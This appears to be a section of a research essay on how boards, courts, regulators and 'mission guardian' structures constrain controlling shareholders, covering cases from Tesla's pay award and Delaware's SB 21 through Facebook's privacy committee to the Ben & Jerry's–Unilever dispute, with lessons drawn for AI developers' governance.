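The rights help only if shareholders use them. A 2013 study found that Italian investors submitted a minority list in just 40% of board elections. Assaf Hamdani and Yishay Yafeh found that Israeli institutional investors often did not vote on directors even when they had the power to block the controller's candidates. An investor with 1% of a company gets 1% of the benefit of a better director but pays the full cost of finding one. The controller also knows much more than other investors about how each director has behaved in private meetings.

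For this reason, Bebchuk and Hamdani think a veto is the minimum and probably not enough. They would let the controller and other shareholders choose these directors together at first, then leave reappointment and removal to the other shareholders alone. A director who had opposed the controller could then keep the seat. The UK rule was weaker. If the controller and the other shareholders disagreed about a candidate, the company could hold a second vote after 90 days, which the controller could win alone.

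Critics worry that directors loyal to someone other than the controller would make boards less cooperative, obstruct the controller's plans or serve the private aims of a large minority investor. Bebchuk and Hamdani try to limit these risks by proposing only a few such directors and giving them a leading role only in decisions where the controller has a conflict of interest. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) build on this proposal in their work on controlling shareholders.

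At an AI developer, directors chosen by outside investors would have good reason to stop a founder from overpaying himself, but less reason to delay a profitable product because it might harm the public. A board meant to protect the public therefore has to be elected by people whose interests are closer to the public's, and they are harder to find than shareholders who object to a founder enriching himself at their expense.

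### When Delaware courts trust a committee

US law has relied more on judging what directors do than on changing who elects them. Delaware judges normally defer to a board's business decisions. But when a controlling shareholder stands on both sides of a deal, the judges have traditionally applied a much stricter test called entire fairness, which requires the defendants to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Because this test is expensive and hard to pass, controllers have a strong reason to follow whatever procedure lets them avoid it.

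In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that approval by an independent committee only shifted the burden of proof, so the shareholders suing had to show the deal was unfair. Leo Strine, then a judge on Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, later explained why a committee might not be enough by comparing the controller to an "800-pound gorilla" who wants the rest of the bananas and the independent directors to "little chimpanzees" who can't be expected to stand in the way.

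*Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014) gave controllers a way to avoid the fairness test altogether. The controller had to make the deal conditional from the start on approval by both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders' votes. The committee had to be free to hire its own advisers and to reject the deal for good, and it had to negotiate carefully over the price. The shareholders had to vote with full information and without coercion. The case concerned the Perelman buyout after which two of the four committee members joined the boards of his other companies. The shareholder vote matters because a controller cannot offer board seats to thousands of shareholders.

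Courts often accepted less outside freezeouts. When shareholders want to sue a controller on the company's behalf, for example, they generally have to show that the directors can't judge the claim fairly. In a case about Martha Stewart's media company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that her 94% of the votes was not enough to cast doubt on the other directors' independence. It did doubt the independence of a director at the games company Zynga who co-owned a private plane with the controlling shareholder. The judges looked for personal ties beyond the controller's power to elect directors, which Bebchuk and Hamdani see as the main problem.

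*A Declaration of Independence* (Seitz, 2023) discusses committees for deals with controllers and for decisions about lawsuits. Collins Seitz was then Delaware's chief justice, and in April 2024 his court set stricter rules in a case about the dating company Match. A controller that wanted to avoid the fairness test had to get approval from both an independent committee and the minority shareholders for any deal that gave it a special benefit. Every member of the committee had to be independent, not just most of them.

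*Control and Its Discontents* (Fisch and Solomon, 2024) argued that the courts had come to scrutinize controllers too closely outside freezeouts and similar deals, especially when controllers acted simply as shareholders. A controller who owns a large share of the company has a financial interest in running it well, and lawsuits can discourage good deals.

### Tesla's 2018 pay award

*Tornetta v. Musk* tested these rules on a founder who held far less than half the votes. In 2018, Tesla's board granted Musk stock options in twelve parts, each covering about 1% of the company's shares. He would earn them as Tesla reached targets for market value and for sales or profits. The options could be worth up to $55.8 billion, and shareholders other than Musk and his brother approved them with about 73% of the votes cast. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued.

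Musk held about 22% of the votes when the board approved the award. Lin notes that in an earlier case over Tesla's purchase of the solar company SolarCity, a judge had found it "reasonably conceivable" that such a stake made Musk a controller, given his influence over the company and the board. In January 2024, after a full trial over the award, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery ruled that Musk had controlled Tesla at least for the purposes of the award, and she cancelled it.

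McCormick found that the directors had barely negotiated. Several had close personal or financial ties to Musk, and the company's top lawyer, who worked on the award, had once been his divorce lawyer. Musk proposed much of the plan himself, and he testified that he had in effect been negotiating against himself. Shareholders had approved the award, but their vote didn't make it valid, because Tesla had wrongly told them that the directors were independent and had left out important facts about the process.

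The court also asked whether Tesla needed to offer so much. Musk owned 22% of the company, so he already stood to gain about $11 billion from every $50 billion increase in its value. A committee bargaining hard for the other shareholders would probably have raised this point. The Tesla committee did not press it, which is good evidence that the directors did not constrain him.

Tesla's shareholders approved the award again in June 2024, but in December McCormick refused to change her decision. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025. It reasoned that Musk had done the work and met the targets, so cancelling the options would leave him unpaid for six years of service. The court awarded the shareholders $1 in damages and did not overturn McCormick's findings about Musk's control or the board's process.

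Musk therefore kept the entire pay award the board had given him, the largest in corporate history. The lawsuit exposed how the directors had behaved, and for almost two years it looked as though a court could undo the award, but in the end neither the directors nor the lawsuit constrained him. By then Musk had also moved Tesla's legal home to Texas with shareholders' approval, so Delaware company law did not govern its later decisions.

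### The 2025 statute

Other companies with powerful founders were also leaving Delaware or considering it. In March 2025, the state's legislature responded with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which made it much easier for a controller's deal to survive a lawsuit. A freezeout still needs approval from both a committee and the other shareholders to get the law's full protection. For any other deal with a controller, either approval is now enough. A controller who gets neither approval can still defend the deal by proving it was fair.

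To qualify, the committee must have at least two members, and the board must have determined that each of them has no material interest in the deal or material ties to anyone who does. The committee must have the power to negotiate and reject the deal. A majority of its disinterested members must approve the deal in good faith, knowing the important facts and without gross negligence. If other shareholders vote instead, the deal must be conditional on their approval, and they must be fully informed and not coerced.

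SB 21 also makes it harder to challenge directors' independence. If the board of a listed company decides that a director meets the stock exchange's independence standards, including in relation to the controller, courts must presume that the director is disinterested. Shareholders need substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption. The statute also contradicts Bebchuk and Hamdani's main argument almost word for word by providing that a director's nomination or election by someone with an interest in the deal is not, by itself, evidence against the director.

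A case like Tornetta's would now be much harder to win. Musk's 22% of the votes would fall well short of the one-third minimum the statute sets for a controller without a majority. Even a founder who counts as a controller can have a pay award approved by a committee alone.

Shareholders challenged SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, arguing that the statute took away powers that Delaware's constitution gives the Court of Chancery and that it unfairly applied to deals made before it passed. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in early 2026, so the statute remains in force. Delaware law now gives more weight to a committee's approval, but the controller can still choose and replace the committee's members.

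## Governance changes after scandals, with and without the controlling owner

A scandal can push a controlling owner to accept directors, committees and inspectors that he or she would have refused before. Researchers can easily count the new directors, but it is harder to tell whether these reforms change the company's decisions, because companies that reform after a scandal are also under closer scrutiny and often short of money or allies.

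### Boards after fraud

*Restoring trust after fraud* (Farber, 2005) studied 87 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had identified as manipulating their accounts. In the year before the fraud came to light, these companies had fewer outside directors and audit committee meetings than a comparison group, and their chief executives were more likely to chair the board. Three years after the discovery, they had about as many outside directors as the comparison companies and held more audit committee meetings.

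Neither the number of analysts following the companies nor the holdings of institutional investors rose, which Farber takes as a sign that the companies still lacked credibility. Companies that improved their governance had better share returns than those that did not, even after adjusting for earnings, and Farber concludes that investors value the improvements. But good directors may prefer to join companies that are already likely to recover, in which case the prospect of recovery would explain the better boards.

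*Governance and Performance Changes after Accusations of Corporate Fraud* (Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2006) covers a wider range of accusations made between 1978 and 2001, including fraud against the government and regulatory violations. Accused companies again added outside directors, both to the board and to the committees that monitor management. Their long-run profits and share returns were then similar to those of matched companies that had not been accused. The reforms may have repaired the companies, or the scandals may have done little lasting damage. Profits and share returns also don't show whether a company stopped the conduct that led to the accusation.

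### Promises made in settlements

Many reforms begin with a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Ferris, Jandik and colleagues (2007), in *Derivative Lawsuits as a Corporate Governance Mechanism*, found that the proportion of outside directors rose around the time of these suits. They took this as evidence that the suits are useful rather than merely a nuisance.

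The content of the settlements is less encouraging. *Corporate Governance in the Courtroom* (Erickson, 2010) followed 182 derivative suits filed in US federal courts in the year to June 2006. Of the 42 suits that public companies settled, 35 included governance reforms, and in 17 of those the company received nothing else. More recently, Cornerstone Research's *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (2026), which covers derivative suits that run alongside other shareholder litigation, found that 93% of the settlements it studied called for such reforms.

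Erickson compared the promises with what the companies had already told investors in their annual filings. Fourteen companies agreed to rules on directors' attendance at meetings, though none had a documented attendance problem. One promised that its directors would attend at least 75% of board meetings, which they had been doing for years. The drug-testing company SFBC International agreed that its independent directors would regularly meet without management, a policy its board had adopted before anyone sued.

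Some of these cases are ambiguous. The chip designer Rambus listed reforms in its 2008 settlement that it had made in 2006, but shareholders had already sued by then, so the suit may have prompted them. Courts have occasionally objected to empty promises. Steptoe's *Judge Sweet Rejects Shareholder Derivative Settlement with Hollow Governance Reforms* describes a case in which the company had offered unspecified training and a commitment to keep its existing code of ethics.

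The settlements also resembled one another even though the allegations differed. Erickson found that they repeatedly included items such as an extra independent director, a lead independent director or a limit on how many other boards a director could join. These items closely matched the general reforms that large pension funds want. A lawyer can copy such a list into an agreement without asking which decision went wrong or who made it. Erickson also cites a body of research that finds no link between independent boards and company performance, although she acknowledges that nobody had tested whether a slightly more independent board catches more misconduct.

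### Reforms with an inspector attached

Prosecutors can demand more than shareholders can. Under a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, the US government holds off prosecuting a company that accepts penalties and promises to change. If the company breaks the agreement, the government can still prosecute. Some agreements require the company to accept a corporate monitor, an outsider who works on site, investigates what went wrong and recommends changes.

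Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, collected 193 of these agreements with listed companies from 2001 to 2019, a third of which required a monitor. They compared later violations, from bribery to pollution, at companies with and without a monitor. While the monitor was on site, monitored companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations, or about 8 to 12 fewer per company. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

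Prosecutors assigned monitors more often when the offense was severe, and less often when the company had reported itself or already had more independent directors. Gallo and colleagues therefore matched companies on their characteristics and the wording of their agreements, and the result held. Selection is also less of a concern because the use of monitors rose and fell with the views of successive administrations, for reasons unrelated to any one company. Violations could also seem to fall if regulators went easy on companies that already had monitors, but the researchers found no drop in environmental inspections.

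Both groups of companies faced the threat of prosecution, so the threat alone cannot explain the gap between them. Having a monitor inside the company, with access to documents and a duty to report, seems to have made a difference while the monitor stayed. Gallo and colleagues also found that the way executives talked about ethics and compliance in the unscripted part of investor calls improved during the monitor's stay, but this improvement also faded afterward. It lasted longer when the monitor had stayed longer or had done the job before.

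The direct cost of monitoring was roughly 2% of net income. Companies with monitors also produced fewer and less valuable patents, and the decline continued after the monitor left. The paper suggests that this may be one reason managers abandoned their commitments afterwards.

*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) compared companies that signed such agreements with companies that pleaded guilty, using cases from 2003 to 2018. A guilty plea gives the company a criminal record but usually leaves its management to decide what to change. Companies that signed agreements were less likely to face another prosecution or an SEC action over their accounts, but more likely to break federal, state and local regulations. Prosecutors choose which companies get which treatment, so existing differences between the companies may explain part of the result. If the reforms caused the rest, they seem to have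 made companies more careful about the offenses prosecutors were watching for without making them more law-abiding in general.

### When the former leader stays as chair

After a scandal, a company's most visible change is often a new chief executive, but the old one does not always leave. Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair*, studied 181 changes of chief executive at US computer hardware, software and electronics companies between 1994 and 2006. The former chief executive was chair of the board right after the handover in 51% of cases, and a year later in 39%.

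The authors measured how much each new chief executive changed the company. One measure combined shifts in spending on advertising, research and administration, each as a share of sales. The others counted companies bought, businesses sold, and senior executives who joined or left. The estimates imply that new chief executives whose predecessors chaired the board all year shifted spending about 24% less than those whose predecessors did not. The first group also sold fewer businesses, and fewer of the old management team left. The authors found no clear effect on the number of companies bought or senior executives hired.

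In the year after the predecessor gave up the chair, the new chief executive shifted more spending, sold more businesses, and both hired and lost more senior executives. Purchases of other companies fell, contrary to the study's prediction. This burst of changes is hard to explain if the new chief executive had agreed with the old strategy all along.

A board that wants continuity may keep the old chief executive as chair and pick a successor who will change little. Quigley and Hambrick adjusted for past performance, whether the new chief executive came from outside, and whether the board had forced the old one out. To correct for motives they couldn't observe, they also predicted who would stay as chair from whether the predecessor was a founder, was over 65, and had faced a more independent board. This correction works only if those traits affect later changes solely by affecting who stays.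 Founders might leave behind a company that resists change whether or not they remain, so the correction could fail for founders, who matter most here.

The study also provides little evidence about what happens after a scandal, since forced departures account for only about 9% of its observations. When the predecessor stayed on as chair, profitability moved about 29% less from its earlier level, in either direction. Adjusting for all the measured changes in strategy barely altered that estimate, so the steadier profitability was mostly due to something else.

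The finding probably understates the problem when a founder holds a majority of the votes. The chairs in this study could set the agenda and influence the successor's pay. A controlling founder can also replace the successor, even after giving up the chair.

### Facebook's privacy committee

None of these averages separates companies whose controller kept power from companies whose controller lost it. Individual cases allow that comparison but cannot show how often governance changes succeed. The six cases below are famous mostly because something went badly wrong, and a company that quietly improved would probably not be among them.

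Of the six, Facebook (now Meta) most closely resembles an AI developer with a dominant founder. In 2012 it accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, not to mislead users about privacy. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had kept sharing people's data with apps their friends used, even when those people had chosen restrictive settings. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order.

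According to the FTC (2019), the order required Facebook to create a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee would choose the members. The privacy committee would approve the company's compliance officers, and only it could remove them. An outside assessor would gather its own evidence and report to the privacy committee every quarter. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launching it. Zuckerberg had to certify each quarter that the company was complying, and he could personally face civil and criminal penalties for certifying falsely.

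The agency said it was "removing unfettered control by Facebook's CEO Mark Zuckerberg" over privacy. Committee members had unusually strong protection against removal. According to the agency, only a supermajority of the board could dismiss one. JD Supra's *FTC Unfriends Facebook*, a legal summary of the order, instead states that shareholders could remove these directors only for cause and with two-thirds of the outstanding shares. Either rule would stop Zuckerberg from dismissing a member alone. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Independent Board Chair* (2024), a shareholder proposal, put his share of the votes at about 58%, a majority but less than two-thirds.

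Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* also bars the board from appointing or removing a committee member unless the nominating committee recommends it. This prevents the chief executive from quietly replacing an uncooperative member between elections. But the board seats of both committees' members depend each year on Zuckerberg's votes. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) still describe it as a controlled company, although they require a majority of independent directors.

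Zuckerberg remained both chair and chief executive of Meta. According to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, most independent shareholders had voted three times to separate the two jobs, but his votes defeated each proposal. Meta appointed a lead independent director instead.

The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement with Facebook by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, argued that it left the company's structure and financial incentives largely unchanged. Facebook would still earn more by collecting more data, and Mark Zuckerberg would still run it.

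In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the new order. The outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy program, which the agency said posed substantial risks to the public. The agency also alleged that some app developers had kept access to private data until mid-2020, after Facebook had promised to cut them off, and that the company had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids.

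Some of these allegations count more against the committee than others. The problems with Messenger Kids ended in mid-2019, before the new order took effect in 2020. The developers' access also began before the order and continued only briefly after it took effect. The assessor's findings are the most relevant because they concern the program the committee was supposed to oversee, but Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023) notes that heavy redactions obscure what the gaps were. EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, from privacy campaigners, concluded that the 2020 order seemed ineffective. The public evidence supports a narrower criticism. The assessor found problems, so that part of the system worked, but the company had not fixed them well enough to satisfy the regulator.

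The agency's proposed remedy relied less on directors. Under the 2020 order, the assessor could report a problem to a committee of directors. The proposal would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied. It would also have banned the company from making money from data about users under 18.

Shareholders brought their own claims against Zuckerberg and other directors over privacy oversight and the board's approval of the $5 billion payment. Meta's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) records that the defendants denied wrongdoing. The order covers privacy, so it affects Meta's decisions about AI only where they involve users' data.

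### Tesla, Samsung and Volkswagen

Tesla's reforms dealt with a smaller problem, its chief executive's online posts. In August 2018 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking the company private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for misleading investors. Under the settlement that September, Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million, and Musk stepped down as chairman for at least three years. Tesla also had to add two independent directors and have someone approve in advance any statements by Musk that could matter to investors.

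Musk remained chief executive and kept about a fifth of the shares. Robyn Denholm, already a Tesla director, became chair. One of the two new independent directors was Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, who had recently called himself a close friend of Musk.

In February 2019 Musk posted a forecast of Tesla's car production without getting approval, and corrected it hours later. The SEC asked a judge to hold him in contempt, telling the court that he had not sought approval for any post about Tesla since the policy began. The two sides then agreed on a more specific list of topics that needed approval. In May 2020 Musk posted that Tesla's share price was too high, and the shares fell by about 10% that day. The SEC complained to Tesla that the company was failing to enforce the policy. Both the rule and Musk's wishes were on record, and he repeatedly did what he wanted.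 Chancellor McCormick, who later ruled on his pay, described Denholm's oversight of him as lackadaisical.

Lee Jae-yong, the grandson of Samsung's founder, controls the Korean group through a chain of shareholdings among its companies. In 2017 a court convicted him of bribing a friend of the country's president. At a later hearing on his sentence, a judge suggested that Samsung improve its legal compliance. In early 2020, while the court was still deciding his sentence, the group set up an outside compliance committee under a former Supreme Court judge, covering seven of its main companies.

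The committee got some results quickly. It asked Lee to apologize for past conduct, and in May 2020 he did. He also promised to end Samsung's long resistance to trade unions and not to pass control to his children. Samsung Electronics signed its first collective agreement with its unions in August 2021. The committee may deserve some credit for that, but courts had recently convicted Samsung executives of sabotaging union activity, and Lee had a strong reason to look reformed.

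In January 2021 the Seoul High Court decided that the committee was not effective enough to justify a lighter sentence. The judges doubted that it could identify and prevent new kinds of wrongdoing, and they sentenced Lee to two and a half years in prison. He was paroled that August, received a presidential pardon a year later and became executive chairman in October 2022. His family kept its shareholdings throughout. The ruling is unusual because the court examined whether a new oversight body worked instead of treating its existence as enough, and the controller's freedom depended on the answer.

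Volkswagen's emissions scandal led to changes in its executives but not its owners. In 2015 US regulators revealed that the carmaker had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within days. The company created a management board seat for integrity and legal affairs and recruited Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, a former judge, to fill it. She left after just over a year, and Volkswagen said the two sides disagreed about her responsibilities.

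The Porsche and Piëch families held just over half of Volkswagen's votes before and after the scandal, with less than a third of the equity. German companies have a supervisory board that appoints the managers, and employee representatives hold half the seats on Volkswagen's, so the families can't decide everything alone. Still, the new chief executive came from Porsche, and the new chair of Volkswagen's supervisory board had been its finance chief during the years of cheating.

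An outsider had more leverage. After Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the US in 2017, the government installed Larry Thompson to monitor the company for three years. As a Justice Department official in 2003, Thompson had encouraged prosecutors to use agreements that reform companies instead of convicting them. In 2020 he certified that Volkswagen had put a suitable compliance program in place. Decisions about ownership continued as before. When Volkswagen listed its Porsche sports car business in 2022, public investors could buy only non-voting shares, while the families' holding company bought enough voting shares to veto major decisions. The deal went ahead despite objections from some investors.

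### Uber and WeWork

Uber's investors sought to reduce founder Travis Kalanick's voting power as well as remove him as chief executive. He resigned in June 2017, after reports of sexual harassment and other misconduct at the company and after several large investors demanded that he leave. He kept his shares, his board seat and the right to fill two more seats. In September, he used that right to appoint two directors without consulting the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi.

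The board responded in October by voting to end the extra votes attached to some shares, including Kalanick's. The change took effect in January 2018, when the Japanese investment company SoftBank bought a large stake. Kalanick stayed on the board until the end of 2019 but never returned as chief executive, unlike Sam Altman, who returned to that role at OpenAI within days of his dismissal.

Uber's most telling decision, to disclose a data theft, came before the extra votes ended. In 2016 hackers had stolen data about 57 million Uber users and drivers. The company paid them $100,000 and kept the theft secret. Khosrowshahi made it public in November 2017 and dismissed the security chief. Uber thus handled the same theft differently under the two chief executives. Investigators were looking at Uber by the time of the disclosure, so concealment had also become riskier, but replacing the chief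 executive probably mattered.

Kalanick's loss of control is a more plausible explanation for a later decision. He had called self-driving cars essential to Uber's survival. In December 2020, a year after he left the board, Uber handed its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, in exchange for a stake in that company. The unit was losing a lot of money, and one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in 2018, so Kalanick might have given it up too if he had stayed. But he no longer had the votes to stop the deal, and he has since criticized it.

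WeWork, which rented out shared offices, cut the voting power of its founder, Adam Neumann, in two steps. When it filed to go public in August 2019, his shares carried 20 votes each. Investors objected to this, to his business dealings with the company and to its enormous losses. In September the company cut his votes to ten per share, and then to three when he resigned as chief executive later that month. If all other shares carry one vote, a founder needs 4.8% of the equity to hold half the votes at 20 votes per share, 9.1% at ten and 25% at three. After the first cut, a founder with a tenth of the company could therefore still outvote everyone else. The second cut ended Neumann's majority.

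In October, SoftBank agreed to a rescue that would give it about 80% of WeWork, and Neumann left the board. The new managers cut thousands of jobs and sold several businesses he had bought. In 2024, while WeWork was in bankruptcy, Neumann tried to buy it back, but the company rejected his offer. He had clearly lost control, but WeWork had mainly exchanged one dominant shareholder for another, and SoftBank's money did not prevent the bankruptcy.

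| Company | What changed | What the controller kept | A later decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | Privacy committee, outside assessor, personal certification | Majority of votes; posts of chair and chief executive | FTC alleged in 2023 that the privacy program still had serious gaps |
| Tesla | New chair, two added directors, advance approval of Musk's statements | About a fifth of the shares; post of chief executive | Musk kept posting about Tesla without approval |
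| Samsung | Outside compliance committee | Control through linked shareholdings | Lee accepted unions while awaiting sentence; the court still found the committee inadequate |
| Volkswagen | New executives, integrity chief, US monitor | Just over half of the votes | Porsche listing gave the families a veto and public investors no votes |
| Uber | New chief executive, end of extra votes | Shares and, until 2019, a board seat | Uber gave up the self-driving project Kalanick had called essential |
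| WeWork | Fewer votes per share, founder's exit | Shares, but no control | New managers sold businesses Neumann had bought |

When the controlling owner kept the votes, the clearest changes came under pressure from a court, regulator or prosecutor. Samsung's Lee made concessions on unions while facing prison, and Volkswagen improved its compliance while a government monitor was on site. Outside pressure can also fail, as it did at Tesla, because the SEC left the company to oversee its own chief executive.

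Money may explain the difference between the two groups better than votes do. Uber and WeWork were losing billions of dollars and needed SoftBank, which could insist that the founder give up power before it invested. Facebook, Samsung and Volkswagen did not need a new shareholder to survive. The controller of such a company can usually refuse to give up votes, so there are few cases of a financially healthy company losing its controller after a scandal, and little evidence about what it would then do differently.

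## Boards that can override owners for a social mission

Owners of healthy companies rarely give up power after a scandal, but a buyer may give some up in advance to win a deal. In 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever secured its purchase of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for its progressive politics, by agreeing that a board it did not choose could overrule it on some matters. The arrangement lasted about two decades without an open conflict and then collapsed. Two Harvard scholars now use it as a warning about OpenAI and Anthropic.

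### The bargain of 2000

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reconstruct the terms from Ben & Jerry's founding documents. The new board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to "Class I" directors, who elected their own successors and could be removed only if a majority of them requested it. These directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity and controlled its charitable giving. They could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

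Unilever kept all other powers. It owned all the shares, controlled finances and operations, and appointed the chief executive after consulting the directors. Every employee answered to the chief executive.

The directors say they won some early disputes. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected that this would betray the social mission, and that Unilever then kept the factory open. If so, they constrained the owner, because management had already proposed the closure. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief filed jointly with the directors, adds that they resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards excluding genetically modified ones. The brief also quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time of the purchase, who said of the board, "It isn't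 like Unilever can run out the clock."

### A decision the board could announce but not carry out

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under license since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territory Israel has occupied since 1967, including the West Bank. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that sales in the occupied territory were inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's license at the end of 2022. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law bars a company from refusing to sell in particular places, so leaving the territory meant leaving Israel too.

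The announcement also said that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, who controlled the website, added that sentence against the directors' wishes, so the directors sent NBC News a statement accusing Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, urged the company's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors, who had not consented, sued the following week, but in August a judge declined to block the transfer while the case continued.

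In the settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect the directors' authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. But Unilever rejected the first two groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

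### How the directors lost their seats

In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had withheld payments and blocked statements about Gaza. They later accused it of suppressing criticism of President Donald Trump as well. In March 2025 they alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting Ben & Jerry's activism, as Prakash (2025) reported in *Unilever hit ‘new levels of oppressiveness,’ Ben & Jerry’s claims*. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says Stever resigned voluntarily. The 2000 agreement required Unilever to consult the directors about the post but gave them no veto.

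In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received about $5 million a year from the company, saying that the foundation's trustees were resisting an audit. Ben & Jerry's co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit the ice cream company that September.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as a listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and kept just under 20% of it. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit Class I directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining Class I directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026 the board had two members, both chosen by the owner.

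The former directors argued that Magnum could not remove them unless a majority of them requested it. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he ruled that the agreement gave the directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over the missed payments. Castel acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue, according to Inklebarger's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). Ben & Jerry's itself, which Magnum owns, now seems to have the clearest right to sue over much of the agreement.

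Five days later the company named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. Ben Cohen, the other founder, told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn*) that the company had appointed the directors improperly. The company said the appointments followed the merger agreement. By October the founders were trying to separate the brand from Magnum (Neerman, 2026, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*). Cohen was still campaigning against the owner in December.

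### The argument against unaccountable guardians

Fried and Reiter call people like the Class I directors "mission guardians." These guardians can override investors for the sake of a company's social purpose, and they choose their own successors, so they answer to no one. A company can write a contract that rewards managers for raising profits, but benefit to society is too open-ended for a similar contract, so guardians have no financial reason to pursue the mission well.

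Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little because founders, investors and employees with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", and their second example is OpenAI, where safety-minded researchers left after the directors tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

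As a remedy, they favor letting a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's original design did. Fear of removal should keep guardians from making extreme decisions, protecting investors and making the mission less likely to backfire. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, quotes Fried as saying that such guardians can push a company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far". Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

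### How rare such guardians are

The paper identifies only three companies with guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The count depends on a narrow definition. The company must have investors who want a financial return, and people must have understood from the start that its mission conflicted sharply with the investors' interests. The table shows some of the companies that fail one of these tests.

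| Company | Who controls it | Why Fried and Reiter exclude it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes | No outside investors |
| Mozilla | A nonprofit that owns the whole company | No outside investors |
| Patagonia | A trust with all the voting shares | No outside investors |
| Hershey | A trust with about 80% of the votes, which supports a school | The school depends on Hershey's profits |
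| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most directors | Its grants depend on Novo Nordisk's profits |

The news agency Reuters is harder to exclude. When it sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a separate company, run by trustees, a single Founders Share. This share let the company outvote all other shareholders to protect Reuters's independence and freedom from bias. Reuters's rules also barred any one investor from owning more than 15%. In 2007 the trustees waived that limit so that Thomson, a publisher controlled by a Canadian family, could take Reuters over. Fried and Reiter could reply that unbiased news is good for business, so the mission never sharply conflicted with investors' interests.

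But Ben & Jerry's mission also arguably looked compatible with profits in 2000. Its listed priorities were mostly about sustainability, ingredients and charity, and progressive politics helped sell the ice cream. Fried and Reiter themselves write that nobody would have imagined the later fight over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A mission that looks compatible with profits at the start therefore doesn't rule out a severe conflict between the two later.

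The rarity of such boards is also weak evidence that investors have rejected the idea. Since 1969, US tax law has generally stopped a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a business's votes. Whether there are three cases or somewhat more, there are too few to estimate how often such boards fail. The Ben & Jerry's board worked for about twenty years before it failed.

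### Too much power or too little

The dispute harmed Unilever's investors, but it is hard to measure how much. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a short period around the 2021 announcement. But the company also published disappointing results that week, with rising commodity costs reducing its expected profit margins. Jope announced his retirement after a failed attempt to buy the drugmaker GSK's consumer health business, which had angered shareholders for reasons unrelated to Ben & Jerry's. The harm from the lawsuits, and from the years executives spent on them, is clearer.

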